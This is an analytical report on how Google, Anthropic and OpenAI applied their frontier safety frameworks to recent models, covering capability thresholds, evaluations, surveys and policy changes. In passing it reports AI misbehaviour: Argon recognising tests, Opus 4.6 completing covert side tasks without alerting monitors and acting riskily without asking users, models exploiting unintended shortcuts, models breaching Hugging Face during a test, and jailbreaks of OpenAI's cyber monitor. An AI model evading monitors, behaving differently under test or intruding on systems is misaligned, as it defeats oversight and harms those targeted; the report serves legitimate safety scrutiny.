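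The change weakens Google's commitments because Google no longer counts the ability among its most serious thresholds, so a model that reaches it needs no safety case. It also strengthens them, because the TCL has explicit rules for deciding whether the risk is acceptable, which the exploratory CCL lacked. The TCL also has periodic reviews, which cover high-risk uses inside Google as well. But TCLs have no alert thresholds, so a model can reach this one without any earlier alert. According to Google's summary of the Argon tests, the next major model may have done so.

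### Gemini 4 Argon

Help Net Security's *Google says Gemini 4 Argon can find and patch critical software flaws* (2026) reported on 1 October that Google had first given Argon to vetted cyber defenders. The defenders and Google's own teams were to get a version without cyber guardrails. Google normally has to assess a new frontier model against its thresholds before any external release. Version 3.1 makes an exception for low-risk releases, such as those to a small number of trusted testers, if the governance body accepts the risk. The exception might cover the defenders' version, or Google may have completed the assessment beforehand.

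Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) followed in October. In the summary, quoted at length by the newsletter writer thezvi in *Gemini 4 Argon*, Google reported a significant step up in dangerous capabilities. Google wrote that it "cannot rule out the unmitigated model approaching" three thresholds: the cyber CCL, the CBRN CCL for biological information, and the TCL for stealth and situational awareness. The "unmitigated model" is the model without its safeguards.

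The word "approaching" makes this hard to interpret. Taken literally, the statement is weaker than the previous year's cyber alerts, since an alert already means that a CCL may be near. But Google also wrote that the cyber finding indicated a potential for significant help to attackers, and it added new safeguards, which is closer to the older designation, "cannot rule out being at the CCL". thezvi took the finding to mean that Argon had potentially crossed key thresholds, and called Google's table of thresholds "very sloppy and confusing".

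It matters which reading is right because version 3.1 requires a safety case for a model that has reached a CCL, but is unclear about whether a model that might have reached one also needs a safety case. On either reading, Google did not claim that Argon had definitely reached a CCL. On AI research, where the CCLs concern large-scale automation and faster progress, Google found no significant end-to-end acceleration, though AI was taking over some parts of the work with humans still involved.

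Argon was also much more likely than earlier models to recognise that it was being tested. If a model behaves differently when it notices a test, a low score is weaker evidence that it lacks an ability. Google examined the problem as part of its CBRN assessment, and thezvi found evidence both for and against a large effect.

Google made Argon generally available after about two weeks of restricted access. Punto Informatico's *Gemini 4 Argon* describes three layers of real-time protection against attempts to get around the model's restrictions. One analyses each request in the context of the conversation, another looks for harmful requests that seem innocent, and a third monitors the model's reasoning and can end the conversation. Google reported that Argon blocked more CBRN prompts than earlier models.

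Google had a stronger cyber model, Gemini 4 Carbon, by the end of the month, and again limited access to selected defenders at first. Help Net Security's *Google says Gemini 4 Carbon beats its predecessors at finding and fixing* (2026) reports that it scored 88.2 per cent at finding vulnerabilities in real software, in a test without guardrails, but mentions no finding about the CCL. If Carbon comes from the same basic training run as Argon, Google's framework treats it as a version of the same model. Carbon would then need a full assessment only if Google believed the gain in capability could undermine its case for accepting Argon's risks.

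### Late and thin reports

Google made Gemini 2.5 Pro available in March 2025, and critics complained that it published the model's safety results only weeks later and in too little detail. Google stated in the model card that it updates these cards from time to time and publishes a detailed technical report once per model family, after general release. It had published the report for the 2.5 family by August, when the Deep Think model card cited it.

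Google could also point to its alert thresholds. Its tests of Gemini 2.0 had given it confidence that Gemini 2.5 was unlikely to reach any CCL, so by its own reasoning the release was low-risk even before the new results were public. This is a fair reply to the suggestion that the release was reckless, but outsiders still had to trust Google until the results appeared. The argument also no longer applies once a model reaches an alert threshold, because Google cannot then use that model's tests to conclude that the next model is unlikely to reach the CCL. For cyber, this was the case from Gemini 2.5 Pro onwards, so prompt publication became more important just as the critics were complaining about delays.

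The complaint about detail is only partly fair. The Future of Life Institute's *Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) rated the CBRN part of the card as moderately detailed, the same grade it gave OpenAI's. Meta got a lower grade because it mentioned tests without giving any numbers.

Google has since published much more. Gemini 3 Pro had a separate report on the framework's tests, although thezvi objected that Google did not name the outside testers, so nobody could confirm their findings. thezvi welcomed the length of the 217-page Argon report but often could not tell what a score meant, and noticed that Google compared Argon with Gemini 3.8 Flash on some measures and Gemini 3.1 Pro on others, so that Argon always came out ahead.

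## Anthropic's AI research threshold and the Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6 decisions

In November 2025, Anthropic's new model, Claude Opus 4.5, passed most of the tests that the company had been using to show that its models could not replace a junior AI researcher. Anthropic still determined that the model had not crossed its AI research threshold, and it reached the same conclusion about Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026. Both times, it acknowledged that the threshold was getting harder to rule out. Later that February, it replaced the whole policy with one that did not include the threshold.

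### What the threshold required

Version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy, which applied to both models, had two thresholds for AI research and development. A model reached the lower one, AI R&D-4, if it could fully automate the work of an entry-level remote researcher at Anthropic. It reached the higher one, AI R&D-5, if it could speed up AI progress to twice its average rate from 2018 to 2024.

Anthropic worried that automated research could accelerate progress until the company's methods of assessing and reducing risk no longer worked. A more direct danger is that an AI system that does much of a company's research has many chances to sabotage that work, for example by interfering with how the company trains or tests its next model. It might do so if it is misaligned, meaning that it pursues goals its developers did not intend.

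If a model crossed AI R&D-4, the company had to apply ASL-3 security and write an "affirmative case" identifying the most immediate risks from misaligned models and explaining how Anthropic had reduced them to an acceptable level. The case had to include evidence about the model's abilities, its alignment and safeguards such as monitoring. Anthropic released both Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6 under the ASL-3 safeguards it had first activated in May 2025, so crossing AI R&D-4 would have added only the written case.

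### Opus 4.5 and the tests it outgrew

Anthropic had previously ruled out AI R&D-4 with automated tests. Like most of its tests for Opus 4, these were rule-out tests, so a score above the cutoff meant only that Anthropic had to look more closely.

| Task | Anthropic's line | Opus 4.5's result |
|---|---|---|
| Speed up a piece of low-level code | 100× | 252× |
| Speed up the training of a small language model | 4× | 16.5× |
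| Train a simulated four-legged robot, two variants | 12 | 19.5 and 19.2 |
| Build software that helps a weaker model do better at a text-based task | 0.9 | 0.975 at best, with an average below the line |
| Forecast a time series, easy variant (lower is better) | 5.8 | 5.66 |
| Forecast a time series, hard variant (lower is better) | 5.3 | 5.71 |
| Write a compiler for an unfamiliar programming language | 90% of test cases | 93.7% of basic cases, 69.4% of complex ones |
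| Scaled-down versions of Anthropic's own research projects | 0.6 | 0.604 |
| Fix 45 software bugs, each more than an hour's work | More than half | 21 |

Anthropic concluded that the first group of tests (every row except the last two) was "no longer useful as rule-out evidence". It estimates that most of the lines Opus 4.5 crossed correspond to roughly four to eight hours of work for a human expert, and that the complex compiler cases, which the model clearly failed, correspond to about 40 hours. This supports Anthropic's view that models will soon solve any short, well-defined task but will still struggle with projects that last for weeks.

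Anthropic also found it noteworthy that the model had "just barely reached" its cutoffs. That description fits the research projects, where the model scored 0.604 against a cutoff of 0.6, but not the language-model task, where the result was four times the cutoff.

The policy allowed Anthropic to treat both AI research thresholds as ruled out if a model could not yet do a wide range of software tasks lasting two to eight hours. Opus 4.5 fixed 21 of the 45 bugs, just under the halfway mark that Anthropic used for this checkpoint, but Anthropic did not rely on that result. A determination based on it would have been fragile, since two more fixes would have reversed it, and hard to reconcile with the model's success on other tasks of similar length.

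Anthropic instead surveyed 18 technical employees, most of them among the 30 heaviest internal users of Claude Code, the company's programming tool. Each spent over two hours trying the model on their own research tasks, estimated how much more productive it made them, and answered whether it could completely automate the job of a junior machine-learning researcher. None thought it could, although two described it as a near-complete replacement for an entry-level researcher, with significant caveats. The median estimated productivity gain was 100 per cent and the mean was 220 per cent.

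Anthropic had decided that the survey would count towards ruling out the threshold if fewer than half of the participants thought the model could automate the job and the median boost was below 3×. This standard was lenient, because eight of the 18 participants could have answered yes without changing the outcome, although such a split among expert users would have been alarming. The choice of the median also mattered, because a mean gain of 220 per cent is 3.2 times the usual output, which exceeds the 3× limit. Using the median was defensible because it is less sensitive to a few enthusiastic answers, but Anthropic acknowledged that both the survey and its thresholds were new and likely to change.

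The unanimous answer to the main question was still meaningful evidence. Participants said Opus 4.5 did very well on clearly specified tasks but lacked a human colleague's grasp of the overall goal. Anthropic expected the model to struggle to investigate problems, work with others and stay on course for several weeks.

Anthropic also thought it plausible that models with highly effective scaffolding, the software that lets a model use tools and organise its work, "may not be very far away" from the threshold. This sits awkwardly with the policy, which required Anthropic to show that a model was unlikely to reach a threshold without surprising advances in widely available tools and techniques. Better scaffolding would hardly be surprising. In the survey, most participants said they would rather lose Opus 4.5 than Claude Code, so they already attributed more of their gains to the software than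 to the model.

Anthropic had similar doubts about whether Opus 4.5 had reached CBRN-4, the threshold for help to state-level weapons programmes. It determined that the model was below the threshold, but this was "less clear" than it would have liked. In a trial with experts, the model was meaningfully more helpful than its predecessors, though participants' protocols still contained errors that would have caused failure. Part of the uncertainty came from the threat model, because Anthropic had limited access to information about state programmes and did not know which abilities would help them most.

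### The Opus 4.6 survey

Anthropic wrote that the survey and staff impressions had "also" informed its determination for Opus 4.5. It wrote that its determination for Opus 4.6 was "primarily" based on them, because the model had again roughly reached the cutoffs on the automated tests. As before, the Responsible Scaling Officer and the chief executive made the decision.

METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) gives the most detailed public account of the second survey. Anthropic used the survey again in its first Risk Report, published in February 2026, and gave METR the questions and some information about the answers.

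This time 16 employees took part. The key question was whether Opus 4.6 could become a drop-in replacement for an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements in scaffolding and tools. This was a better question than the one about Opus 4.5 because it covered improvements after release. But the lowest answer available was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)". If all 16 had put the chance at 40 per cent, they would all have chosen that answer, and the result would have looked like a unanimous finding that the model was below the threshold.

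Five participants initially chose a higher answer. Anthropic contacted them and reported that they had either been thinking of an easier or different threshold or become more pessimistic about the model on reflection. It then stated that none of the participants believed Opus 4.6 met the threshold. METR learned that one of the five had never directly answered the question. It considered Anthropic's statement inaccurate and expected Anthropic to correct it.

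Anthropic contacted only those whose answers implied a higher risk, so the process could correct mistakes in one direction only. Following up on surprising answers is reasonable in itself, since people often misread survey questions. METR saw summaries of the conversations and found no reason to think that Anthropic had put strong pressure on anyone. It was more concerned about the survey's wording. Anthropic told employees at the start that the survey was one of the main inputs for ruling ASL-4 "out or in", and the key table asked about abilities that "we don't expect to see" within three months. Based on its earlier experiments with software developers, METR also doubted that people can accurately judge AI's effect on their own work.

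METR nevertheless agreed that the risk of Opus 4.6 causing a catastrophe by automating research was very low. It based this on its own tests and on months of public use without any credible report of the model automating a dangerous field of research. METR would probably have disagreed if it had only had the evidence in Anthropic's original report. Anthropic could have vetoed the review's publication, but METR reported that Anthropic removed nothing from it.

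The determination was probably right, but Anthropic had not shown this very well. In a statement on 10 February, Anthropic conceded that ruling out the threshold now required assessments "more subjective than we would like". No automated test could replicate months of work with colleagues, so the company had to ask its own employees how capable the model was.

### A sabotage report instead of a precaution

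When it released Opus 4.5, Anthropic promised to write a sabotage risk report for every future frontier model that clearly exceeded Opus 4.5's capabilities. These reports would meet the standard of the affirmative case that AI R&D-4 required. Anthropic said this would let it comply with its policy "without making difficult calls about edge cases".

Anthropic prepared the first report under this promise for Opus 4.6 and published it on 10 February 2026, shortly after the model's release. The report assesses how the model might sabotage work and what safeguards Anthropic had against this. According to the model's system card, Opus 4.6 misbehaved about as rarely as Opus 4.5 overall, but it was better at completing suspicious side tasks without triggering automated monitors. It also sometimes took risky actions in coding and computer use without asking the user first. Anthropic judged that none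 of this was serious enough to affect its decision to release the model.

Outsiders could check part of the argument. Before reviewing the Risk Report, METR had reviewed the sabotage report, including five passages that Anthropic removed from the public version.

Anthropic could instead have applied the policy's precautionary rule and treated the threshold as crossed, as it had with the biological weapons threshold for Opus 4. This would have been easy for AI R&D-4, because ASL-3 security was already in place and Anthropic was willing to write the case.

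For Opus 4.6, the two approaches led to much the same safeguards. They differed more for Opus 4.5, because Anthropic's promise covered only later, more capable models. Anthropic had published a sabotage report for Opus 4, which it believed would satisfy the requirement for that model, but it carried out only a preliminary alignment audit for Opus 4.5. The audit found less misaligned behaviour than in any other recent frontier model, and Anthropic strongly believed it could make at least as good a case as it had for Opus 4. If it had treated the threshold as crossed, it would have had to make that case in full.

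Anthropic would also have had to confirm that Opus 4.5 was far from AI R&D-5. That would probably have been easy, but doing so would have drawn attention to a threshold whose safeguards the company had not yet worked out.

Anthropic had once hoped that reaching a threshold would help it persuade governments and other companies to act. A voluntary sabotage report for a model officially below the threshold was less likely to persuade them. Still, writing the report was a better response to weak evidence than just repeating that the threshold had not been crossed, and Anthropic was open about its reasons for writing it.

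### Version 3.0

On 24 February, two weeks after the sabotage report, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) took effect. It separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of other companies from what it recommends for the whole industry. The recommendations are more ambitious, and Anthropic does not commit to following them if other companies don't.

Anthropic came to see the fixed lists of safeguards behind the ASLs as too rigid for future models, and now uses the levels mainly to describe the protections it already has. The main instrument is the Risk Report, which Anthropic publishes every three to six months to explain what its models can do, what could go wrong, how well its safeguards work and whether the benefits justify the remaining risk. A separate Frontier Safety Roadmap sets public goals for improving the safeguards. Anthropic does not treat these goals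 as hard commitments, but promises to grade its own progress on them.

| | Version 2.2 | Version 3.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Automating an entry-level researcher | A threshold that requires ASL-3 security and a case about misalignment | No separate threshold |
| Fitting two years of AI progress into one | At least ASL-4 security, meant to stop theft by states | Similar security recommended for the industry, while Anthropic plans ambitious security research |
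| Risk of sabotage by AI systems | A full case at AI R&D-4 | Discussed in Risk Reports once sabotage is plausible |
| Required safeguards not ready | Interim measures, withdrawal of the model or a pause in training | Delay only in certain competitive situations |

The new policy therefore dropped AI R&D-4 just as Anthropic was finding it hard to rule out that its models had reached that threshold. The new threshold for automated research is much closer to the old AI R&D-5, which models were further from reaching. The new policy is broader in one respect, because it requires Anthropic to discuss sabotage once an AI system has enough access and ability to make it plausible, even if the system could not replace a researcher.

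The most controversial change was to the pledge to pause. Anthropic had described version 2.2 as a commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without safeguards to keep the risk acceptable. If the company could not protect a model well enough, even with interim measures, it would withdraw the model or delete its weights. It would also pause training any equally capable model until the required security was ready.

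Under version 3.0, Anthropic commits to delaying development in two situations. The first is when it has, or will soon have, a "highly capable" model (one that reaches the new threshold for automated research) and there is clear evidence that no competitor is close behind. It will then wait until it has a strong argument that catastrophic risk is under control, or until it no longer has a significant lead. The second is when there is strong evidence that every competitor with such a model has good safeguards. Anthropic will then wait until its own are at least as good.

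Neither commitment applies if several companies are close together and one of them is careless. A pause would probably hurt Anthropic most in this situation, which may also be the most dangerous one for everyone else.

The old pledge was also conditional. In a footnote to version 2.2, Anthropic reserved the right to lower its requirements if another developer passed a threshold, or was about to, without equivalent safeguards and thereby posed a serious risk to the world. Anthropic would then have had to acknowledge the overall danger and press the US government for regulation. Anthropic previously had to pause unless that exception applied, but under version 3.0 it has to pause only if it has good evidence about its competitors, which it admits it will often lack.

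### What counts as doubling AI progress

In version 3.0, Anthropic defined the new research threshold as the ability to "compress two years of 2018 – 2024 AI progress into a single year". Some readers found this unclear, since it could refer to the pace of AI progress or to the productivity of researchers. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.1* (2026), which took effect on 2 April, specifies that the threshold refers to the pace of progress.

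Anthropic explains the difference with an example in which, in a normal year, developers use three times as much computation and their algorithms become three times as efficient. Together, these make a 9x increase in what version 3.1 calls "effective scaleup". A second such year would bring the total to 81x, so doubling the rate of progress means achieving about 81x in one year, not 18x. Doubling researchers' productivity would not necessarily achieve that, because twice the effort does not always bring twice the progress. The 9x is only an illustration. In version 2.2, Anthropic had estimated the historical rate at about 35x a year, which put the doubled rate at roughly 1,000x.

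A developer meets the clarified threshold if it has models that could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at no more than about five times the cost. It also meets the threshold if it observes or expects a doubled rate of progress that is plausibly due in large part to automated research, and not to more staff or computing power.

Anthropic presented this as a clarification that did not significantly change the policy, but the second route replaced a historical baseline with a hypothetical one. Anthropic now has to compare actual progress with the progress it would expect if AI had not contributed significantly to the research. Nobody can observe that hypothetical progress, and it becomes harder to estimate as researchers rely more on AI. However, Anthropic does not need proof that automation caused the doubling, and a forecast is enough. It relied on such expectations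 in the November 2026 filing in which it judged that it had met its threshold for AI-accelerated research.

### Why Anthropic changed the rules

Anthropic gave three reasons for rewriting the policy. First, it had found the thresholds much more ambiguous than it expected. Models clearly approached them, but the available tests could not show whether they had crossed them. Second, governments had been slow to act on AI safety and were paying more attention to competitiveness and growth. Third, some of the safeguards for more advanced models might be impossible for one company to achieve. Anthropic cited a report in which the research organisation RAND found that protecting model weights against the most capable states was "currently not possible" and would probably require help from the national security community.

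The argument for dropping the pledge depends mostly on competition. If a careful developer pauses while others continue, the developers with the weakest protections set the pace, and the careful one can no longer do safety research on the most advanced models. The world might then be less safe than if nobody had paused. Anthropic acknowledged that this situation had not yet arisen but thought it likely enough to prepare for.

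The Opus cases strongly support the first reason. Anthropic's best automated tests of AI research had stopped being useful, and a survey with an answer as broad as "less than 50 per cent" was a poor replacement. But ambiguity does not explain why Anthropic had to drop the pledge. The old policy's precautionary rule already covered ambiguous results, and Anthropic considered the safeguards it had introduced for Opus 4 under that rule a success. Anthropic pointed out that uncertain measurements made it harder to persuade governments, but they did not prevent the company from applying its own safeguards.

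Ambiguity about whether a model had crossed a threshold was a serious problem for Anthropic only if it could not provide the safeguards that threshold required. AI R&D-4 did not yet pose this problem, because it required a level of security that Anthropic said it had reached and a document that it was able to write. CBRN-4 came much closer, because Anthropic expected it to require ASL-4 safeguards, which the company had never specified, and had found the threshold difficult to rule out in November 2025. If Anthropic had been unable to rule it out for a later model, the precautionary rule would have required the company to meet an unwritten standard or stop.

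Critics can therefore argue that Anthropic changed the rules when they were about to become hard to follow, much as SaferAI had feared in 2024. A promise to pause matters most when competitors are close and pausing is hard, but the new policy no longer requires a pause in those conditions. Anthropic had also anticipated the problem of competition in the footnote to version 2.2, and could have kept the pledge until a competitor triggered the exception.

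In Anthropic's defence, it changed the policy openly, explained its reasons and did so before determining that any model had reached the higher thresholds. It considered formally keeping the pledge by defining the ASL-4 safeguards so loosely that it was sure to meet them, but rejected this because it would have defeated the purpose of the policy. The new version also adds some checks. The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must both approve the Risk Report if Anthropic's decision to go ahead relies heavily on the argument that competitors pose similar risks. An outside reviewer must examine any report that covers a highly capable model and leaves out important information.

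These checks make it easier for outsiders to see what risks Anthropic is taking, but they do not require it to stop. In version 3.1, Anthropic added that it would "strongly consider" pausing even in cases its commitments do not cover. It postponed the first stage of training its next model in November 2026, as a precaution. A company that takes safety seriously may well pause without a rule, but the original pledge was meant to bind Anthropic even if commercial pressure made it less willing to pause.

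## OpenAI's cybersecurity levels, from High in February 2026 to Critical in September 2026

On 5 February 2026, OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a model for writing software and the first it treated as High in cybersecurity. It designated another model, GPT-6 Astra, as Critical on 1 September. The February decision was precautionary, like the company's earlier decision about biology for ChatGPT agent. The Astra decision also began as a precaution, but within four weeks OpenAI had concluded that the model met the Critical threshold.

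### What High and Critical mean

Both levels concern exploits, which are programs or inputs that take advantage of software flaws. A zero-day exploit uses a flaw that the software's makers do not yet know about, so no fix exists. A hardened system has extra defences that make flaws harder to exploit.

In its 2025 framework, OpenAI treats a model as High if it removes bottlenecks to scaling cyber operations by automating either whole attacks on "reasonably hardened" targets or the discovery and exploitation of useful vulnerabilities.

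A model reaches Critical if, with suitable tools and no human help, it can find flaws in many hardened critical systems and write working zero-day exploits of "all severity levels" for them. It also reaches Critical if it can plan and carry out a new attack strategy against hardened targets when given only a broad goal.

At the High level, OpenAI is concerned that attackers could carry out many more of the attacks that already happen. At the Critical level, it is concerned that one person could cause a catastrophe by attacking military systems, industrial systems or OpenAI itself. The definitions contain no numbers, so OpenAI has to decide how many systems count as "many" and how well defended a system must be to count as "hardened".

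A model that is High in cybersecurity needs the same security controls and misuse safeguards as one that is High in biology. It also needs safeguards against misalignment before "large-scale internal deployment", which are not required for a model that is High only in biology. OpenAI included this requirement because a model that is good at hacking might be able to escape its test environment or disable the systems that monitor it.

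### The evidence on GPT-5.3-Codex

OpenAI warned in December 2025 that its upcoming models might reach High. Its models' scores had risen from 27 per cent in August to 76 per cent in November on capture-the-flag challenges, hacking puzzles in which the solver must find hidden text.

OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) explains how the company reached its decision two months later. OpenAI had studied past cyber incidents that caused severe harm and found that each one required three skills: finding advanced exploits, automating an attack from start to finish, and working consistently enough to cause damage at scale or avoid discovery. It chose a test for each skill and set a "canary threshold" for each test.

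| Skill | Test | GPT-5.2-Codex | GPT-5.3-Codex |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finding and exploiting flaws | Professional-level capture-the-flag challenges | About the same | About the same |
| Consistency | CVE-Bench, a set of real flaws in web applications | 87% | 90% |
| Whole attacks | Cyber Range, 15 scenarios in simulated networks | 8 passed | 12 passed |

GPT-5.3-Codex was the first model to pass all three thresholds. OpenAI had kept GPT-5.2-Codex below High because it was not consistent enough, but the two models' CVE-Bench scores were very close. OpenAI ran 34 challenges three times each, so a 3-point difference is about three attempts out of 102. If the threshold was between the two scores, chance could easily have put the models on different sides of it.

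The Cyber Range results are better evidence of a real improvement. GPT-5.3-Codex solved one scenario that earlier models had solved only with explicit hints, and in two others it found unintended shortcuts that OpenAI then had to close. However, a model passed a scenario if it succeeded at least once in 16 attempts, so a pass does not show that it could carry out the attack reliably.

OpenAI considered success on all three tests necessary but not sufficient for High. The simulated networks had no active defenders and fewer distractions than real ones, and CVE-Bench covered only web applications. All three were therefore rule-out tests, like most of the tests Anthropic ran on Claude Opus 4.

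Irregular, a security company that tests AI models, found a smaller change. GPT-5.3-Codex did better than GPT-5.2-Codex at simulated network attacks (86 per cent against 68), slightly worse at finding and exploiting vulnerabilities (72 against 75) and about the same at avoiding detection. It solved none of the challenges in CyScenarioBench, a set of long, multi-stage attacks. This suggests the model may well have been below High. Treating it as High was still a reasonable precaution, because OpenAI had used its own three tests to justify rating earlier models below the threshold, and GPT-5.3-Codex failed none of them.

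### Safeguards with known gaps

Cyber safeguards are difficult to design because defenders need many of the same skills as attackers. OpenAI therefore trained GPT-5.3-Codex to refuse clearly harmful actions, such as stealing credentials, but only limit its help with riskier work that could have a legitimate purpose. Two automated monitors checked conversations, as they did for biology. Users who often asked for high-risk help had to verify their identity through a new programme, Trusted Access for Cyber.

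OpenAI also redirected high-risk requests to GPT-5.2, a model with weaker cyber skills, according to its developer page *Cyber Safety*. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI withheld full API access at launch, which would have let customers automate the new model at scale.

On a deliberately difficult test set, the more thorough of the two monitors caught only 77.8 per cent of the risky user prompts and 88.8 per cent of the risky answers. Most of what it flagged was acceptable, and OpenAI acknowledged that so many false alarms could delay the detection of real attackers.

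Using earlier models, outside testers spent 1,375 hours looking for universal jailbreaks that would get past this monitor, and found six complete ones and 14 partial ones. The UK AI Security Institute developed a universal jailbreak in about ten hours. Within 200 tries per request, it got forbidden answers to 77.8 per cent of the requests in a set OpenAI supplied.

OpenAI decided not to delay the release because of these results. It argued that jailbreaks would be hard to discover, and that it could still detect people who used them and fix new ones quickly. The institute's result weakens the first argument, at least for skilled attackers. The case for release therefore depended mostly on detection, which the false alarms made harder. The Safety Advisory Group nevertheless found that the safeguards sufficiently minimised the risk.

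### The dispute over misalignment safeguards

The Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex without the misalignment safeguards its framework required. *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026) reported the allegation five days after the release.

OpenAI replied that it needed those safeguards only if a model combined High cyber capability with long-range autonomy, the ability to carry out a long series of actions without human direction. It said GPT-5.3-Codex had not shown this ability. OpenAI had already made this argument in the model's system card, where it called the framework's wording "ambiguous" and promised to clarify it in a later version. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, thought the wording was unambiguous.

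The framework's text mostly supports the critics. It lists misalignment safeguards as an unconditional requirement for High cyber models. The words "in conjunction with", which OpenAI quoted in its defence, come from the neighbouring description of the risk. The section on long-range autonomy gives OpenAI some support, because it calls for a misalignment report when a model has both that ability and a High capability. But that provision would still have a purpose on the critics' reading, since High models in biology have no separate misalignment requirement.

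An appendix to the framework also allows OpenAI to meet the requirement by showing that a model lacks autonomous capability. This suggests that OpenAI was meant to argue this within the safeguards report, rather than use it as a reason not to write one. OpenAI would have found the argument hard to make, because the appendix calls for evaluations of long-range autonomy and OpenAI admitted it had no robust ones. It relied instead on substitute tests and the judgement of its own experts, including the Safety Advisory Group.

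The evidence on autonomy was mixed. Irregular's CyScenarioBench result supported OpenAI's view that the model could not complete long attacks alone. But the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation saw the model make meaningful progress on difficult cyber tasks over tens of hours. The Midas Project pointed out that an earlier, less advanced OpenAI model had already led public rankings for autonomous work.

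OpenAI monitored how its staff used the model, but it checked the model's actions only afterwards. OpenAI conceded that this would not have been adequate for a safeguards report on internal deployment, so if the requirement applied, OpenAI had probably not met it.

California's SB 53, in force since January, requires large AI companies to follow their published safety frameworks and forbids misleading statements about whether they do. Violations can cost millions of dollars. OpenAI said it was confident that it had complied, and the state's Attorney General would neither confirm nor deny an investigation, according to Nolan. No regulator appears to have publicly ruled on the allegation.

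### Calls for a Critical designation in July

By July 2026, OpenAI's newest public model was GPT-5.6 Sol, which the company also treated as High. During an OpenAI test that month, Sol and a more capable unreleased model broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

Several critics thought the incident showed that OpenAI already had a Critical model. Calvin, quoted in *AI safety experts say OpenAI’s rogue models may mean the company has* (Nolan, 2026), thought the unreleased model appeared to meet the definition of Critical. He asked whether OpenAI disputed this and whether it would have Critical safeguards in place before continuing. Tyler Johnston, the founder of the Midas Project, also thought a plain reading of the definition pointed to Critical, but he acknowledged that the phrase "all severity levels" might require more serious exploits than the models had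 used.

One breach cannot show that a model can attack "many" hardened systems, as the first part of the definition requires. The critics had a better case under the second part, which concerns new attack strategies and does not include the word "many". Whether they were right depends on how new the strategy was and how well hardened the targets were, and the framework defines neither term.

OpenAI did not answer the question directly and promised a technical report. On 7 August, it said it had assessed its previous models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, as High rather than Critical. It did not name the unreleased model from the incident or explain why an attack of this kind fell short of Critical.

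The incident also reopened the February dispute. The models had reportedly worked on their own for days, so OpenAI could hardly argue that they lacked long-range autonomy. Johnston asked where the misalignment safeguards were now.

### From a precaution to a finding

On the night of 6 August, after several days of testing Astra, OpenAI concluded that it could not rule out Critical capability, and it announced this the next day. The framework commits OpenAI to publishing results for major deployments, but Astra was still unreleased, so OpenAI disclosed the finding earlier than it had to. OpenAI also said that Astra had not been involved in the Hugging Face breach.

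The company introduced stricter controls at the same time, including isolated test environments, limited access to networks and tools, and encryption of the model's weights. Automated monitors would follow Astra's reasoning whenever it worked as an agent, including during training, and alert staff to risky behaviour. OpenAI paused internal work with Astra that did not yet meet the new requirements. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) adds that new versions had to pass alignment tests before staff could use them, and that only a restricted group could use them at first.

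OpenAI announced on 1 September that it now believed Astra met the Critical threshold. The outcome was clearer than in the earlier precautionary cases, where Anthropic never publicly settled whether Claude Opus 4 had crossed its biological weapons threshold and OpenAI did not settle the question for ChatGPT agent.

This is partly because cyber capabilities are much easier to test. A developer can give a model a copy of real software in an isolated laboratory and check whether the model's exploit works. It can't let a model help make a real biological weapon, so it has to test biological capabilities with quizzes, written plans and harmless laboratory work.

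### The tests behind the Critical designation

OpenAI had already retired two of the three tests it used in February, the capture-the-flag challenges and CVE-Bench, because its models scored too high on them. Astra then got a perfect score on one of the replacements, ExploitBench. This benchmark tests whether a model can turn 41 known vulnerabilities in V8, a widely used JavaScript engine, into working exploits.

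That result was less impressive than it looks, because Astra's training data may have included information about these older flaws. In one task, Astra failed to exploit the flaw it had been given but succeeded by recalling a different one. Android Central's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra with hacking risks in check* reports that Astra scored 42.4 per cent on ExploitGym, a broader set of 869 known vulnerabilities.

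To deal with the contamination, OpenAI built a new set of 20 serious V8 vulnerabilities that became public between June and August 2026, after Astra's training data ended. Astra still succeeded much more often than GPT-5.6 Sol and used far less computation. It also found and exploited two flaws that nobody had reported.

Those two discoveries matter more for the designation than the scores. Both V8 tests give the model a known vulnerability, but the first part of the Critical definition is about finding unknown ones. Sandbox Bench, a new internal test, is closer to the definition because all but one of its flaws were zero-days. Astra succeeded on 10 of 22 targets and GPT-5.6 Sol on one.

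The most direct evidence came from tests on a widely used web browser and the core of an operating system. OpenAI's experts gave Astra a goal, the source code and common research tools. They supervised it for safety but could not suggest ideas or steer its work. Astra could divide the work among up to 64 copies of itself.

Astra took 29 hours to develop a working attack on the browser. The experts then found that this version lacked some of the official release's protections, so they asked Astra to adapt its attack to that release, which took another 12 hours. The attack on the operating system, which was in a hardened configuration, succeeded within 12 hours. OpenAI reported the flaws to the software's makers and withheld the product names because users might not yet have installed fixes.

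Irregular's results support the claim of a large improvement but not every part of the designation.

| Irregular's test | GPT-5.6 Sol | Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Finding and exploiting flaws in real software and hardware | 34 of 226 | 86 of 226 |
| Elite challenges, the hardest in that set | 0 of 7 | 0 of 7 |
| CyScenarioBench, challenges solved at least once | 6 of 10 | 9 of 10 |

In February, GPT-5.3-Codex solved nothing on CyScenarioBench. Astra found serious zero-day vulnerabilities in browsers, mobile phones and cloud databases. But Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target, while OpenAI reported two successful attacks on hardened software.

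The two findings may be compatible. OpenAI and Irregular may have meant different things by "hardened", and OpenAI's set-up, with 64 copies of the model and many hours of work, may have produced stronger results. Still, the claim that Astra could defeat hardened systems depends heavily on OpenAI's own tests, which outsiders cannot repeat without knowing which products OpenAI tested.

Two successful attacks are also few for a definition that uses the word "many". OpenAI's conclusion is reasonable if these two targets are typical of well-protected software, and the range of Irregular's discoveries makes that more plausible. Waiting for a more complete demonstration would have left a very capable model under weaker controls.

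OpenAI did not change the status of any released model. Astra scored much higher than GPT-5.6 Sol on most of these tests, which partly supports OpenAI's decision to leave Sol at High, although Sol's low scores do not rule out the second route to Critical.

### What development could continue

OpenAI's framework requires it to halt development at the Critical level. To help readers judge whether OpenAI followed this rule, this table lists what the company held back and what it allowed.

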